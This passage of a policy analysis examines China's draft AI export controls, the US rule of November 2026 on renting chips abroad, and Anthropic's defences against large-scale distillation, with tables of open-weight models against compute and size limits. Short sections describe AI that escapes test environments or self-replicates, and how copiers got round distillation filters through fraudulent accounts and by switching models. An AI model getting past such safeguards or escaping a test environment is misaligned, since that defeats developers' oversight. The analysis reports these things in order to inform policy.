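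The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. These details are easier to give for a contract with one customer than for a public download, which has no single recipient and no price. But the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, says it is unsettled which activities a company has to register.

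ChinaTalk reports that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a temporary registration system, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The ministry similarly says it wants to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against risks in the meantime.

### Three tests for restricting a model

The draft would restrict the export of a large model's weights if the model meets any one of three tests:

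- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its capability is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The same restriction would cover the model's source code, its architecture, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and methods that make training or use more efficient. So a company could need a licence to export a model's source code even if it kept the weights in China.

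The United States used the same compute figure in its framework of January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, which ChinaTalk cites, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. Models reach the size limit much more easily, because it counts all of a model's parameters and not only the active ones. For example, suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about one-eleventh of the compute limit, but the model is well above the size limit. Its developer could avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might be nearly as good.

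The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, in China or abroad, but does not name any. They might rank models by overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and a top-ten place in any of these could be enough to meet the test. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if dozens of models are more capable.

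This test also has a timing problem. Outsiders usually rank a model after its release. If a company publishes the weights on launch day, the model may not have a ranking yet, and by the time it does, the weights are public and outside the control. If the company first offers the model through an API, the model could already be in the top ten when the company wants to publish the weights. If the ministry refused permission, the company could wait until newer models had pushed its model out of the top ten, provided the model stayed below the other two limits. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

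The restriction might extend to software that isn't itself a model. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that the draft covers methods for making models answer requests faster and more cheaply when those methods accompany a restricted model. DeepSeek published one such system, DeepInfer, on 20 October, in the week after the announcement. DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ranked first in use on OpenRouter, so it might need a licence if officials accept OpenRouter as a ranking body.

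### Models trained on sensitive data

A model could also come under control because of its training data. Chinese law defines "important data" as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and a smaller class of "core data" whose leak could do particularly serious harm. The draft would restrict the export of models trained on important data and prohibit the export of models trained on core data and offered as services. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, these controls would apply even if the data never left China.

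The draft makes two exceptions for important data. One applies if a developer could lawfully obtain the data from public sources. The other applies if the data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training set and does not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned. For this second exception, the developer must also take security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data. For a training set the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, 0.1% is about 16 billion tokens.

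The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Under that reading, a model trained only on public web pages would not be restricted. The law firm treats the data rule and the tests of size and rank as separate entries, so a model with two trillion parameters would need a licence whatever its training data.

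### Technologies that could not leave China

The prohibitions also cover AI that writes malicious code, adapts it to get past defences and disguises it to avoid detection. The ban would apply only to technology that reaches set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville lists escaping from a test environment and self-replication among the abilities concerned. The draft would also ban exporting high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) used in such sensitive settings, as well as highly accurate deepfake detectors for data crossing China's borders. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would only require a licence, probably because defenders use it too.

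For uncontrolled users, the ban on malicious code could be the most important entry. A general-purpose model can write such code if it is good enough at programming. If the ban covers general-purpose models, it would in effect bar the release of any model with that capability, and no licence, automatic or otherwise, could exempt one. If it covers only tools built for attack, a company could publish a general-purpose model with the same skill. The law firm thinks officials may consider a system's intended use when classifying it, which would favour the narrower reading.

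### What stays free

The Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), are more specific about what the controls exclude than about what they cover. The ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this would apply to a model that met one of the three tests.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
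|---|---|
| App, website, API or online software | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Copy in the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Copy on a foreign customer's servers | Licence, apparently an ordinary one |

The ministry says most AI technology could still be exported freely. Customers abroad would be affected only if a Chinese company withheld the weights of a future model.

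Two of these categories need clearer limits. A model that runs on a user's laptop has to be stored there, weights included, so whether supplying it to a foreign user counts as exporting a model depends on what officials consider a lightweight version. The ministry's assurance about online services concerns *restricted* models, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use a *prohibited* model, such as one trained on core data, through an app.

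Under the Chinese draft, as under the American framework of 2025, a company would find it easier to publish its weights for everyone than to give them to one foreign customer. But the draft would require permission to publish, even if officials always granted it, whereas the American framework required none.

### The automatic licence

The ministry describes the automatic licence with the phrase 即报即出, roughly "report and export at once", and says the procedure would "basically" achieve this. A company would apply, receive the licence and publish. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expect no obstacle to international exchange.

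Nobody can yet tell how quickly this would happen, because China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. It has one for goods, which it uses to monitor trade, and Colville reports that an automatic import licence usually takes ten working days. A similar wait for model weights would add about half a month to a lag of six or seven months, or less if companies applied while still testing the model.

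Officials could also use the procedure to hold a model back. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that under the draft's biomedical entries, an exporter eligible for automatic approval must still obtain it. An official could leave an application unanswered, decide that a release does not qualify for the automatic procedure, or classify the model under one of the prohibitions. The ministries could also change the catalogue. Colville expects them to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, but he thinks the draft would give them the means to "delay, block, or channel" the best ones.

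China has used slow licensing in this way before. After it imposed export controls on rare earths in April 2025, the ministry took so long to process applications that supplies to other countries collapsed. The case shows that a government can restrict exports without formally refusing anything, although it involved ordinary licences and so doesn't show how an automatic procedure would work.

### The first registrations

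The first news about the registration system came within a week, on 22 October, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing and for licensing their technology abroad. MiniMax confirmed the next day that it had registered some recently released models and some not yet released, according to a Reuters report cited in Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

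In these cases, both companies evidently treated an open release as something to register, which settles one doubt about the form, and registration took six days or less. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) has a headline that overstates what happened, because the post it quotes describes a registration, not an approval. The automatic licence does not exist yet, so nobody has tested how officials would handle one.

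Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the post also did not identify the models, the destination countries or any individual permits, so it is impossible to check whether either company registered a model that met one of the three tests. An account close to the government also had a reason to publicise two quick successes while foreign customers were worried about losing access. If another company had waited longer or given up, the public would probably not have heard about it.

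### Security, secrets, leverage or paperwork

The ministry's main reason for the controls is security. It warns that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and it wants AI to remain under human control. Western arguments for withholding weights are similar. These concerns explain the ban on malicious code well, but not the automatic licence for open releases. Officials who fear that a criminal group will obtain a restricted model have little reason to make publishing it easier than selling it to one known customer.

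The ministry separately says it supports openness because it wants AI to contribute to shared prosperity, and it promises to help countries of the Global South build their own capacity. There is also a commercial motive, since blocking open releases would damage China's own industry. Chinese companies have gained trust and customers worldwide by publishing their models, and ChinaTalk describes openness as an important part of how they compete with American developers.

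ChinaTalk sees the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly as protecting intellectual property, and the analysts in Global Times also mention the outflow of core technologies. An easy licence for publication can still fit these aims. Publishing weights gives them to competitors, but an open-weight developer usually keeps its training data and training code secret, and the draft would cover the code. The draft would also cover the sale of a whole company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk expects that a similar sale would need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company had moved abroad.

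The controls could also give Beijing something to bargain with. According to ChinaTalk, the catalogue has in recent years mostly listed technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the latest draft is "more than routine maintenance". The ministry says it is routine and not directed at any country.

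Controls on weights would give Beijing less leverage than controls on rare earths. A factory that loses its supply of rare-earth magnets has to stop production, whereas a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it indefinitely. Beijing could threaten only to withhold later models. That would still matter to businesses that expect to replace their model every few months. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian companies that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

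In the only two known cases so far, the controls have amounted to a quick registration. This is consistent with officials mainly wanting information, but also with their wanting a power to use later, because a government that plans to bargain with a restriction has no reason to apply it at the start. The final rules will give better evidence of which they want. Officials would find it difficult to obstruct exports if the ministry had to issue a licence automatically after a short deadline, while an open-ended review would leave the decision with them.

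### What developers have done since

In July Webster suggested watching for two signs of government limits: developers keeping their best models closed after publishing earlier ones, and open-weight models with deliberate restrictions built in. Both had appeared by November. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

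The timing suggests that the draft influenced these companies, and a developer that expects a ban on exporting malicious-code technology has good reason to remove that ability from its models. But Alibaba had already kept its top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Developers may also be worried about misuse themselves. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has warned that models' cyber abilities are approaching the point of real harm.

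If Chinese developers continue in this way, the lag in general capability could stay the same while the lag in cyber capability grows. How much it grows depends on how developers limit that capability. If Tencent only trained Hy4 to refuse requests for attack code, users could easily undo that training. If it kept the relevant material out of training, an attacker would have to teach the model the skill, which takes more data, money and expertise.

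## Measures against the developers of open models

Unlike the Chinese government, the US government cannot decide whether a Chinese company publishes its weights, but it can try to slow the company down before it has a model to publish. Supporters think this can keep the American lead without restricting American developers. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that new chip controls will "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

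Chip controls and defences against distillation are both meant to make catching up with the frontier take longer, and either can slow many developers at once. The US government has also tried to discourage Americans from using finished Chinese models. This affects who uses a model, but not what the model can do or when its weights are released.

### Fewer chips, longer training

A developer with fewer chips needs more time for the same training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would take 77 days on 3,000 chips and 154 days on half as many, which adds two and a half months to the developer's catch-up time. The developer could limit the delay by training a smaller model, finding more efficient methods or getting chips elsewhere.

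The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry. Exporters also need a licence to sell advanced chips to any buyer whose parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country (Holland & Knight, June 2026).

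But the government has also loosened the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. A seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to US customers. The Chinese buyer must also keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

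### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this market grew. A rule of October 2023 prohibited sending advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not make clear whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

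Data-centre operators had some reason to think this business was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

The best-known company in this market is Megaspeed, based in Singapore, which sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspect it of moving Nvidia chips into China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Renting and smuggling would give Chinese developers similar computing power, but a rule about customers can only stop law-abiding data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies. Stopping smugglers requires inspections and prosecutions.

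### The rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion framework of January 2025, including its control on closed weights.

The main new control covers data centres outside the United States that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. A supplier that knows a data centre does or will do this needs a licence to send it advanced chips. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

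The rule requires a supplier to check its customers' customers. If a Malaysian data centre cannot or will not show who owns the companies that rent from it, the supplier must presume that the sale needs a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where a different exception applies. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

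"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of its newer B300s, would exceed this limit. At 16 bits per operation, the limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. The table shows how long a training run would take if a developer had the whole allowance to itself and used 40% of the peak speed.

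| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | 100 days |
| A model at the EU threshold | 10^25 | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| A model at China's proposed compute limit | 10^26 | 10 to 11 years |

Training with 8-bit operations would roughly halve these times. So the limit leaves room for experiments and medium-sized models, but a developer that depended on one such data centre could not keep up with the frontier.

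The developer could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, including those linked by network, so training one model across all of them might break the rule. But other work, such as generating practice problems or answering customers' questions, is easier to split between sites.

The rule has two other gaps. National Law Review points out that the text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos. The same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would have to find out what the customer runs on them.

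### Who will enforce it

The rule's legal basis is disputed. The bureau claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers from Congress. A data centre challenging the rule could cite both that bill and the bureau's earlier advice.

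Enforcement also depends on the Commerce Department, which had resisted such restrictions for some time, according to CNN's sources, cited by the Hindustan Times. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless told CNN that it was the first good-faith attempt in a year and a half to close the loopholes.

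If the rule works, it could limit what open-weight models can do by reducing the computing power available to train them. But it would slow Chinese closed models just as much, and it would not affect weights that are already public. It might also encourage publication, because a company with too few chips to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let foreign hosting companies run the model. A chip shortage could therefore make the company take longer to catch up with the frontier but wait less time before publishing its weights.

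### How much the shortage matters

There is good evidence that Chinese developers want more computing power than they can legally buy. They rented computing power abroad on a large scale, despite the expense and some legal risk. Epoch AI estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026 also used much less training compute than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B of 2024.

It is much harder to tell how many months the chip shortage delays these developers. A developer may use little compute because it lacks chips or because it has found a more efficient method, and the shortage may itself be the reason it looked for one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about 5 index points of the best closed model in July 2026, so the shortage did not keep Moonshot far behind. But with more chips, Moonshot might have finished Kimi K3 sooner or trained a better model.

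Developers also need chips to test many methods on smaller models before the final training run. A team that can run only half as many experiments will probably take longer to find a good method. Estimates of training compute leave out this work, so they could miss much of the effect of the controls.

### What distillation copies

A developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to use distillation, which means training its own model (the *student*) on the outputs of a stronger one (the *teacher*). To make its model better at repairing software, for example, the developer might collect 100,000 faulty programs, ask the teacher to fix each one, and keep the repairs that pass a test. It would then train the student to produce the same repairs and, if possible, the reasoning behind them.

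The teacher model gives the student a worked solution straight away. Otherwise, the student might have to attempt each repair hundreds of times before it found a solution worth learning from. The teacher's written reasoning is therefore more valuable than its final answer alone. Distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that frontier developers regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

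Distillation passes on only what shows up in the teacher's answers, not the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods. Skills the developer never asks about may not transfer, and a weak student may copy the style of an answer without being able to solve new problems. The developer therefore still needs a good model of its own to start from, and training one takes chips. It also has to wait until it can access the teacher, so distillation can't reduce catch-up time to zero. To overtake the teacher, the student needs some other source of improvement.

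A student model is also unlikely to inherit all of its teacher's safeguards. Closed developers rely partly on filters and monitoring that run alongside the model on their servers, and a student trained on the model's helpful answers gets none of these. An open-weight student can therefore let people use, without monitoring, a capability that the teacher's developer offered only with it.

### Anthropic's count of the copying

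In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing at least seven companies and citing much larger numbers.

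| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

The increase since February does not measure how fast copying grew, because the two reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting copying. Not every exchange was used to train another model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot presented Claude's answers to its customers as Kimi's. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and do research, which could speed up its work without any distillation.

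If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That would be a very large collection of worked examples for the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and write code, though it could not replace ordinary training.

The number of exchanges seems to be a poor guide to results. Z.ai had the fewest of the four companies, about 2.3% of Alibaba's total. Yet CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that an American government testing centre later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far in cybersecurity. Z.ai may have asked better questions, learned more from other companies' models, or relied mostly on its own work. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or check which company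 was behind which account, because the records belong to Anthropic, which competes with all four companies.

### The agencies' advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says that they have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. This would matter for chip controls because, according to the advisory as summarised in the Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, copying reduces the need for computing power, electricity and basic research.

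Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions that DeepSeek published under the same names. The advisory also lists a version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, among the models Moonshot copied.

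The advisory also says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used these data only in the last weeks of training. They might have improved the model's reasoning or coding, but Moonshot must have built most of the model before then.

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones that learn from Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry has a point about double standards regarding the method itself, but Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid this kind of copying. Anthropic's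 complaint is about fraudulent accounts, which the ministry did not address except to call the American companies' geographic restrictions unfair.

### How many months distillation saves

The public claims about how much time copying saves are too vague to convert into months. The agencies write of "significantly shorter" development timelines. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says copying takes a fraction of the time and cost of original development. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, calling copying part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

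The measured lag doesn't show how much time distillation saves either, because it already reflects any help the Chinese developers got. A company that is six months behind with distillation might be seven months behind without it, or twelve. The companies went to great trouble to distill, which suggests they found it worthwhile. But a developer might distill to save money or to improve one skill, such as coding, and gain little time overall.

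A developer could get a better estimate by training two copies of the same model, one with a teacher's answers and one without, and measuring how much extra work the second needs to reach the same score. Anthropic's new defences could also provide a rough test. If copying from Claude saves a lot of time, the companies that relied on it most should fall further behind in the months after losing access, especially in reasoning and coding.

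### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that, on early evidence, new methods had reduced the amount of data taken by about 90 to 99%. The largest improvement was for Claude's written reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, copiers now obtain 1 to 10% as much of this reasoning as before, and the system wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand requests.

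CNN Chile describes several measures Anthropic has taken. A filter detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and users who keep trying face tighter limits. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. The company says it gave up significant revenue, and some honest developers had to update their software.

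A 90% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to three companies together in February. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Both figures depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise copying, because copiers who learned to look like ordinary customers would disappear from the count while still collecting data. Anthropic expects that it and the copiers will always be adapting to each other, and says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

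Copiers can also switch to copying a different model. Z.ai first tried to copy cyber skills from Fable 5 but, when the defences spoiled the results, switched to an older Claude model and one from another company. Making Claude hard to copy hardly changes catch-up time if an equally good model remains easy to copy. The joint advisory therefore recommends that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information about suspicious accounts.

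A more controversial recommendation is that companies secretly give suspected copiers worse answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options such as varying the reasoning or passing requests to a weaker model. This could waste a copier's time and spoil its training data, but it could also harm innocent customers. For example, a hospital checking its software for flaws would not know it was getting poor answers. A refusal would at least let the hospital complain or use another model.

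Like chip controls, these defences can change what future open-weight models can do, but models already published will keep the abilities they have. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, went further in April 2026 and argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. He was probably right that a company that relies on copying will find it harder to keep up once the copying stops.

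### Restrictions on American users

A third group of measures concerns American users of Chinese models. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House was considering bans on particular Chinese open-weight models and preferred these to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. The stated reason was national security, although even Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests.

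A ban on a particular model has to define what counts as that model. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the model behind its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. If the government banned Kimi K3 by name, it would have to decide whether the ban also covered models that other companies had built from it, and how much further training would turn one of them into a new model.

The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, along with other companies' services that use DeepSeek's models. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* reports that the department was worried about sensitive data reaching China. This worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's app and API, which send users' questions to the company, but weaker for an agency that runs the published weights on its own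 computers, because the questions stay on those computers. The department said the models also posed other threats, and a hidden flaw in the weights could still affect such an agency.

In November Reuters reported that the administration was considering a third plan, which would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, without forbidding their use. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials hoped to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear how much support the plan had. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service assistant runs on Alibaba's Qwen. A federal website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

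All three measures apply to people who obey the law or have something to lose. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, a criminal group could still run Qwen on its own machines, and the group would not publish a disclosure statement. A ban would also take the model away from defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used a Chinese model to analyse the July attack.

A ban on hosting would have a somewhat wider effect. Few people own computers large enough to run a model like Kimi K3, so some attackers might rent it from an American hosting company. Under a ban, they would have to find a host abroad, or rent general-purpose chips and install the weights themselves. The added cost and effort might stop the least determined attackers.

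Restrictions on use could slow Chinese developers indirectly by reducing their income. DeepSeek loses income when a company stops paying for its API. But a company that runs downloaded weights may be paying the developer nothing, in which case a ban deprives the developer of little beyond publicity and feedback. Sanctions could hurt developers more, because they can cut a developer off from banks, suppliers and paying customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

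### Why the lag shrank while controls grew

The main problem with this approach is that the chip controls appear to have failed, if they were supposed to keep open-weight models far behind the frontier. The United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell from about a year in 2024 to about four months in 2026. Even the better estimate of six or seven months is much shorter than a year.

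The comparison is less evidence against the chip controls than it appears to be. The estimate of one year came largely from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in the United States, where the controls did not apply. The fall therefore partly reflects Chinese developers overtaking Meta as the leading publishers of weights, and does not measure how much the controls slowed Chinese companies. The controls were also weaker than the rules suggest, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad for most of this time, and controls take time to have an effect because companies can keep using the chips they already own.

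Supporters can also reply that the lag might have shrunk further without the chip controls. Suppose a developer's lag fell from twelve months to six. The controls added two months to the lag if it would otherwise have fallen to four, and nothing if it would have fallen to six anyway. The trend is the same in both cases, so it neither supports nor refutes the reply. Supporters who want to show that the controls work need other evidence, such as Chinese developers with less computing power falling behind those with more, or companies postponing models because they could not get chips.

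The November 2026 rule could provide some of that evidence. After the February 2027 deadline, companies that relied on rented foreign chips should begin to fall behind companies that own enough chips in China. The effect might take several months to show, because much of the training for models released that spring will have taken place before the deadline.

The lag in 2027 will be hard to interpret, however, because three changes came within a few weeks of each other. Anthropic announced its new defences on 12 October 2026, China proposed its export controls four days later, and the American rule on rented chips followed in November. One way to separate their effects is to record when each Chinese model first becomes available through an API and when its weights are released. Less computing power or less distillation should delay both dates, while a Chinese export licence should delay only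 the release of the weights.

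## Which open models the measures would reach

The American framework of 2025, California's law and China's draft all use a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On those estimates, the limit would cover none of the Chinese open-weight models that currently determine the lag, even if their developers used four times as much compute.

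### Six models and four tests

Most compute figures for open-weight models are estimates, and some leading models have no published estimate. But a model's active parameter count gives a rough idea of its training compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's total size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company's model card lists 104 billion as active. By the usual formula, training a model with that many active parameters on more than 16 trillion tokens takes over 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot had already trained the much smaller model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

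Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA, so its training compute would pass 10^25 operations at about 17.5 trillion tokens. The table assumes that both companies trained on at least about as much text as Moonshot used for Kimi K2, and that neither exceeded the largest Chinese training runs.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters (trillions) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | At least 2 trillion? | Top ten overall? |
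|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 1 to 2 × 10^25 (calculated) | 2.8 | Probably | No | Yes | Yes, at release |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | China | 1 to 2 × 10^25 (calculated) | 2.4 | Probably | No | Yes | Yes, at release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 (Epoch AI, April version) | 1.7 | Borderline | No | No | Unclear |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Unknown | Under 2 | Unknown | No | No | Unclear |
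| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | Unknown | Under 2 | Unknown | No | No | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 4.9 × 10^24 (Epoch AI) | 0.12 | No | No | No | No |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro comes from the electronics company Xiaomi. The American entry, gpt-oss-120b, is from August 2025. Newer American open-weight models include Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for gpt-oss-120b as "confident". It marks its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro only as "likely".

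The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the leading open-weight models of late 2026 much better than it did those of early 2026. It probably covers Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated training compute is only 3% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the error in such estimates. DeepSeek released an updated version in August, which would be over the threshold if the update took more than another 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

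A limit of 10^26 FLOP would mostly affect American developers. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it calls this figure speculative. xAI has published older models, and Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, thinks the company might eventually publish newer versions of Grok too. The limit would forbid xAI to publish Grok 4, which scores 147 on Epoch's index, even though anyone can already download Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.

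### Large models and capable models

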